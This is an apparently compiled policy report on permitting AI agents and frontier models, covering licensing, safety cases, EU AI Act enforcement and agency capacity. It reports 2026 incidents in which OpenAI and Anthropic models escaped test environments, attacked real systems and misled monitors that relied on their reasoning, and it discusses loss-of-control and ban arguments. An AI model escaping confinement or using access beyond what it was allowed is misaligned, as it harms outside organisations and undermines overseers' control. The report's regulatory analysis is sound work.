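| Confinement | Height, distance and the pilot's sight | Place, weather and type of use | A narrow task |
| Shared failure | Mostly separate pilots and separate mistakes | One order can stop the whole fleet | Recall |

#### Model, product or deployment

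A model is the trained software underneath an AI product, and companies can build many products on one model. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann mentions writing code, giving medical advice and driving vehicles as possible uses. An agency that approves a model once for every use has to judge uses that nobody has described yet, while an agency that reviews each deployment from scratch will examine the same model thousands of times.

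The FDA's approach is the most usable, since it authorises a device for a stated use. An agency could likewise permit an agent to book hospital appointments but not to change medical records, even if the same model could do both. Someone would still have to check the model itself. The EU AI Act regulates by risk and use case instead of technical design, as Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains, but it also puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. A permit scheme could similarly make the developer responsible for what the model can do and how well it is protected from theft, and the deploying firm responsible for the tools and access it gives the agent.

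#### Safe compared with what

Unlike a new car, a new AI agent has no standard version to be compared with. For a narrow task, the natural baseline is a person doing the same work, which Utah used when physicians checked Doctronic's renewals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggests a different baseline for misuse, under which a model's capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model makes the risk significantly higher than it would be without that access.

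Both baselines can miss the effect of scale. An agent with half a person's error rate that does 100 times as many tasks will make 50 times as many errors. It may also make mistakes that a person rarely would. An agency should therefore limit both an agent's error rate and the total harm it could do.

Agents build up a record faster than cars do. By the rule of three, a firm needs 3 million tasks without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. If it runs 10,000 copies that each finish 100 tasks a day, this takes three days. But the result means little unless the agent behaves the same way outside the test and the test tasks resemble those it will meet later. Anthropic, a US AI developer, says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that accurately represent how a system behaves in service.

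#### Updates

An agency could borrow from the regulation of both cars and devices by agreeing with the company in advance on tests for routine updates, and by revising its conditions as the system changes. However, an agent can change a great deal while its model stays the same, if the company gives it a new tool, a password or access to another database. The duty to notify the agency should cover these changes as well as new software.

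Slow approval could also keep a less safe version in service. In Anthropic's simulation of a serious 2026 incident, newer models took harmful actions much less often than the model originally involved, though still at rates the company found concerning. An agency should let a company release an urgent safety fix immediately and should review it afterwards.

In the EU, a developer's duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle rather than restarting with each version, and the European Commission counts that lifecycle from the large initial training run, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). This settles who remains responsible for an updated model, but not how much testing the update needs.

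#### Confinement to a place or task

If a drone stays within its pilot's sight, any damage it does will be mostly local. But an AI agent is limited mostly by software settings, and with an internet connection it can reach distant systems.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had acted outside their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped during an internal security test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected.

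Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented these incidents, and that its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. But the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Nothing in the company's pre-release audits had suggested behaviour this serious.

An agency that grants a permit based on stated operating limits needs proof that the limits work. If a company says that its agent will run only on the company's network, the agency should ask what would stop the agent from leaving. The barrier has to hold even if the agent tries to get past it, and the company should retest it whenever it changes the network. Monitors should also rely more on records of the agent's actions than on its explanations. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed its most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led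 them to treat the environment as simulated.

Medical devices offer the best precedent, because a system that can do only one thing is easier to confine. IDx-DR can only refer a patient or recommend a later test. Limiting agents to one task would rule out much of what people want them for, such as general office work. For broader uses, the agency should assume that the limits will sometimes fail and ask how much damage the agent could then do.

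#### Many copies of one model

Copies of an agent usually share a model, so a weakness that an attacker finds in one copy probably exists in the others. Zoox's fleet has the same problem, and NHTSA's power to stop every car at once is a useful precedent. A similar power over agents would work only while the developer controls the copies. If someone has stolen or downloaded the model, an order to the developer will not stop them from running it. A hospital or bank that relies on an agent also needs people who can take over when it stops.

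Copies of the same model do not always act alike, so testers need to run each situation many times. One model in Anthropic's assessment stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it usually continued when the company reran parts of the incident. In another incident, four separate runs attacked the same target.

Running many copies of a system can make a short operating record look long. If 10,000 copies run for a month, they accumulate about 833 years of operation but are exposed only to that month's software, news and attacks, so a fault that appears only under unusual conditions could remain hidden. A company can limit the damage from some faults by sending an update to a few copies first, but this will not catch a fault that takes a year to appear.

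### Four proposals for permitting frontier models

Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Without an approval requirement, the developer decides whether to release such a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal group recommended safeguards and the company's leadership could approve or reject them.

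#### Licensing

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing. They argued that penalties come only after a violation, so governments may need to require a licence for the riskiest activities, as they do for airlines and banks. A company would need a licence to deploy a new frontier model widely, and would have to meet set safety standards to keep it.

They also considered requiring a licence for development, because a model can be stolen before release, staff may already be using it, and some models are never meant for wide release. A development licence could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cited precedents in US law, which requires a special certificate to test experimental aircraft and registration to hold certain dangerous biological agents.

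*Frontier AI Regulation* also sets out the main objections to licensing. It could slow research, including safety research, and lock in requirements before anyone knows which ones work. An agency that lacks expertise could come to depend on the industry it regulates, and large firms can bear the costs more easily than new ones. The proposed remedies include regular updates to the requirements, independent experts and subsidies for smaller developers. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of the time might be excessive.

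The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for a development licence, since they happened during testing, when a deployment licence would not have helped. A development licence would also need inspections, because an application form would not have revealed that a test environment was connected to the internet.

#### Approval before release, as at the FDA

A licence can cover a company or an activity, whereas FDA-style approval would require an agency to examine the evidence on each product before anyone could sell it. Such approval puts the burden of proof on the developer and can stop a dangerous product from reaching the public. In a January 2022 US poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 52% of respondents supported having a regulator pre-approve certain AI systems.

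Requiring approval before sale could work for a narrow product whose errors can be counted in a trial, but general-purpose agents have no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and without agreed methods one country's regulator cannot easily reuse another's results, according to Tech Policy Press. Supporters could reply that companies would have more reason to develop good tests if they could not sell without them. Until those tests exist, the agency would have to refuse nearly everything or approve systems on weak evidence, and customers might mistake approval for proof of safety.

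#### Safety cases

A safety case is more flexible because the developer chooses the argument and evidence, and the regulator looks for gaps. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) made a similar kind of argument, maintaining that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to later catastrophes.

The obvious objection is that companies would be judging their own products, and their first judgements can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the 2026 incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

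An independent reviewer with access to the underlying records could catch such errors. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents in this way. A regulator could require such a review for high-risk permits and ask the company to state in advance which findings would invalidate its safety case.

#### General duties, with enforcement afterwards

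A government can also let companies release models without permission but require them to keep risks acceptably low. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, while governments urgently build regulators' expertise. Requirements would probably become more specific over time. The recommendation assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty.

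Broad duties are quick to introduce and less likely to go out of date, but they are expensive to enforce, and a fine cannot undo a catastrophe. Supporters can answer that regulators can act before harm occurs by demanding documents and testing models while companies are still developing them. This requires enough staff and a law that covers development.

### Where the law stands

The EU mostly relies on general duties. Most AI systems face no additional obligations under the AI Act, according to the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the Act already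 covers agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, according to the technology news site The Next Web. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

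The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of these powers. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office's questions to developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Formal investigations could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

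#### The research exemption

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, because they happened during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains. The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police testing, but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

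In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) distinguishes the exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service from the exemption for systems that exist solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when it lets its own staff use it, even if the system is never sold. The Act would then cover an agent that helps employees develop the next commercial model, but probably not a small model that researchers train only to study how AI fails.

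That argument still leaves testing before internal use outside the Act. The Commission probably has a stronger case over models that companies later release than over models that never leave the company, because developers' duties to reduce large-scale risks extend back to development. This difference matters for the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

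Some US states address the gap more directly. Pistillo notes that California requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, and an Illinois law explicitly covers development, according to Huxiu. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's policy for meeting its California and EU duties, covers some internal deployment, specifically the risk that a model will get around oversight. The US government has also acted case by case, using export controls against an Anthropic model because of its cyber capabilities (Euronews, 2026).

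A new permit law could avoid the European dispute by stating that the duties to contain models and report escapes apply during training and testing.

### What one agency could handle

Suppose an agency has 60,000 review hours a year and receives 3,000 applications to deploy AI agents. Of these, 2,700 are for known uses and 300 are for new ones. A full review takes 200 hours and a summary review takes 10.

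| Approach | Hours needed | What the agency can finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every application | 600,000 | 300 of the 3,000 |
| Summary review of repeats, full review of new uses | 87,000 | All 2,700 repeats and 165 new uses |
| Categorical rule for repeats, full review of new uses | 60,000 | All 300 new uses |

Even with summary grants, repeat applications take the agency 27,000 hours. If it handles them first, it leaves 135 applications for new uses undecided each year. After two years, 270 would be waiting, and a company with a new use would face a delay of about 20 months.

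With a categorical rule, the agency has exactly enough time for the 300 full reviews, but only if enforcing the rule takes no time. If checking compliance takes 2 hours a year for each of the 2,700 users, the agency can finish only 273 full reviews. It also has to write the rule, which would take as much time as 100 full reviews at the 20,000 hours used in the earlier examples. Compared with summary review, the rule would still make up that time in about 11 months, when the repeats reached the earlier break-even point of 2,500.

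The result depends most on how many applications are repeats. If 600 are new, full reviews alone would take 120,000 hours, twice as many as the agency has. An application to run a familiar model with much wider access may be new even though it looks like a repeat.

At 1,800 hours a person, this agency would have about 33 reviewers. That is close to the size of the EU's enforcement unit, which had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. In an earlier count, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission does not have to approve models before release, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. A permit scheme would add thousands of decisions to the Commission's work.

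Urgent incidents could also crowd out other work. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Euronews that the Commission should not devote its enforcement resources solely to cyber-offence and loss of control.

### A mixed regime

An agency could combine general rules with individual permission as follows:

1. **Write rules for common, low-risk uses.** A firm could start without approval if its agent stays within set limits on access and spending. It would register, keep logs and report serious incidents. The agency could remove a firm from the scheme if it broke the rules.
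2. **Regulate the most capable models before release.** Developers would have to secure them, test the barriers around them and report escapes, whether or not they planned to sell the model.
3. **Require individual permission for new high-risk uses.** The applicant would submit a safety case for a particular use, covering the model, the agent's tools and access, and what would happen if its limits failed. The first permit would cap the number of copies and, where possible, require a person to check actions before they take effect.
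4. **Keep the conditions up to date.** The agency and company would agree tests for routine updates. New tools or wider access would need approval, with public comment on major expansions. The agency could tighten conditions immediately.
5. **Set a trigger for writing a rule.** If a full review takes 200 hours and checking compliance with a rule takes 2, a 20,000-hour rule breaks even after about 101 similar cases. The agency could start drafting at the 50th if more were still arriving, with staff reserved for the work and a fixed deadline.

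For example, a firm might want an agent to pay its invoices. The general rule could allow payments of up to $500 to suppliers that staff had already approved, with a daily limit on the total. An agent that could add suppliers and move any sum would need individual permission. If 50 firms obtained permits with similar safeguards and reported few problems, the agency could start drafting a rule for that use too.

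The difficult part is deciding which uses are low-risk. The agency should judge this by the worst damage an agent could do with its tools and access, since its job description may be misleading. For example, if an agent meant only to summarise emails can also send them, an attacker might trick it into forwarding confidential files. The agency will sometimes misclassify a use, so it needs the power to suspend a general permission quickly.

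### The case for fewer permits

People who want fewer permits can point to a long history of delay. NHTSA took eleven months to decide on Zoox's commercial application, and an AI company might replace its model several times while an agency reviewed it. Thousands of drone operators had to wait for permission to do much the same low-risk work. A firm with lawyers can survive the wait more easily than a start-up, and customers go without the benefits in the meantime. Ordinary liability law can deal with many harms after they occur, without officials having to predict which products will be useful.

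This is a good argument against individual permits for harms that a firm can reverse or pay for. The mixed regime incorporates much of it, since nine-tenths of applicants in the example can start without approval. The argument is less persuasive where one failure could shut down a hospital or injure more people than the company could compensate. For those uses, the agency should publish how long its reviews take and narrow the permit requirement if it cannot keep up. Opponents can reasonably doubt that the agency would narrow it, since agencies rarely give up powers.

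### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban would object that this approach depends on learning from failures. A fleet cap works for cars because a bad decision affects a limited number of vehicles, which the agency can then stop. If an AI system could escape its limits and resist attempts to stop it, the agency might not be able to correct a bad decision. A good record would offer little reassurance, because a system could be useful for years and still be dangerous. Permits might even increase the danger by giving companies a reason to keep building more capable systems.

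Some people close to the industry share part of this concern. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whom it describes as an OpenAI board member and US government adviser, warned that the company was doing too little to make a "catastrophic" loss of control acceptably unlikely. It also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers human extinction from AI very likely. The 2026 incidents were far less severe, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But the incidents show that a developer can be wrong about both its barriers and its model.

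A ban would be hard to enforce, though that does not make the systems safe enough to permit. Lawmakers would have to define the prohibited systems and detect secret development, and a national ban would not stop companies abroad. Uuk reports that the US government opposes international AI regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

The mixed regime is inadequate for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible, because caps, monthly reports and expiry dates depend on the agency being able to correct mistakes after a failure. Such systems should be prohibited by default, with no waivers until there is strong evidence that people can contain and stop them. The prohibition would have to cover development as well as release, because a system could escape before anyone applied for permission to deploy it.
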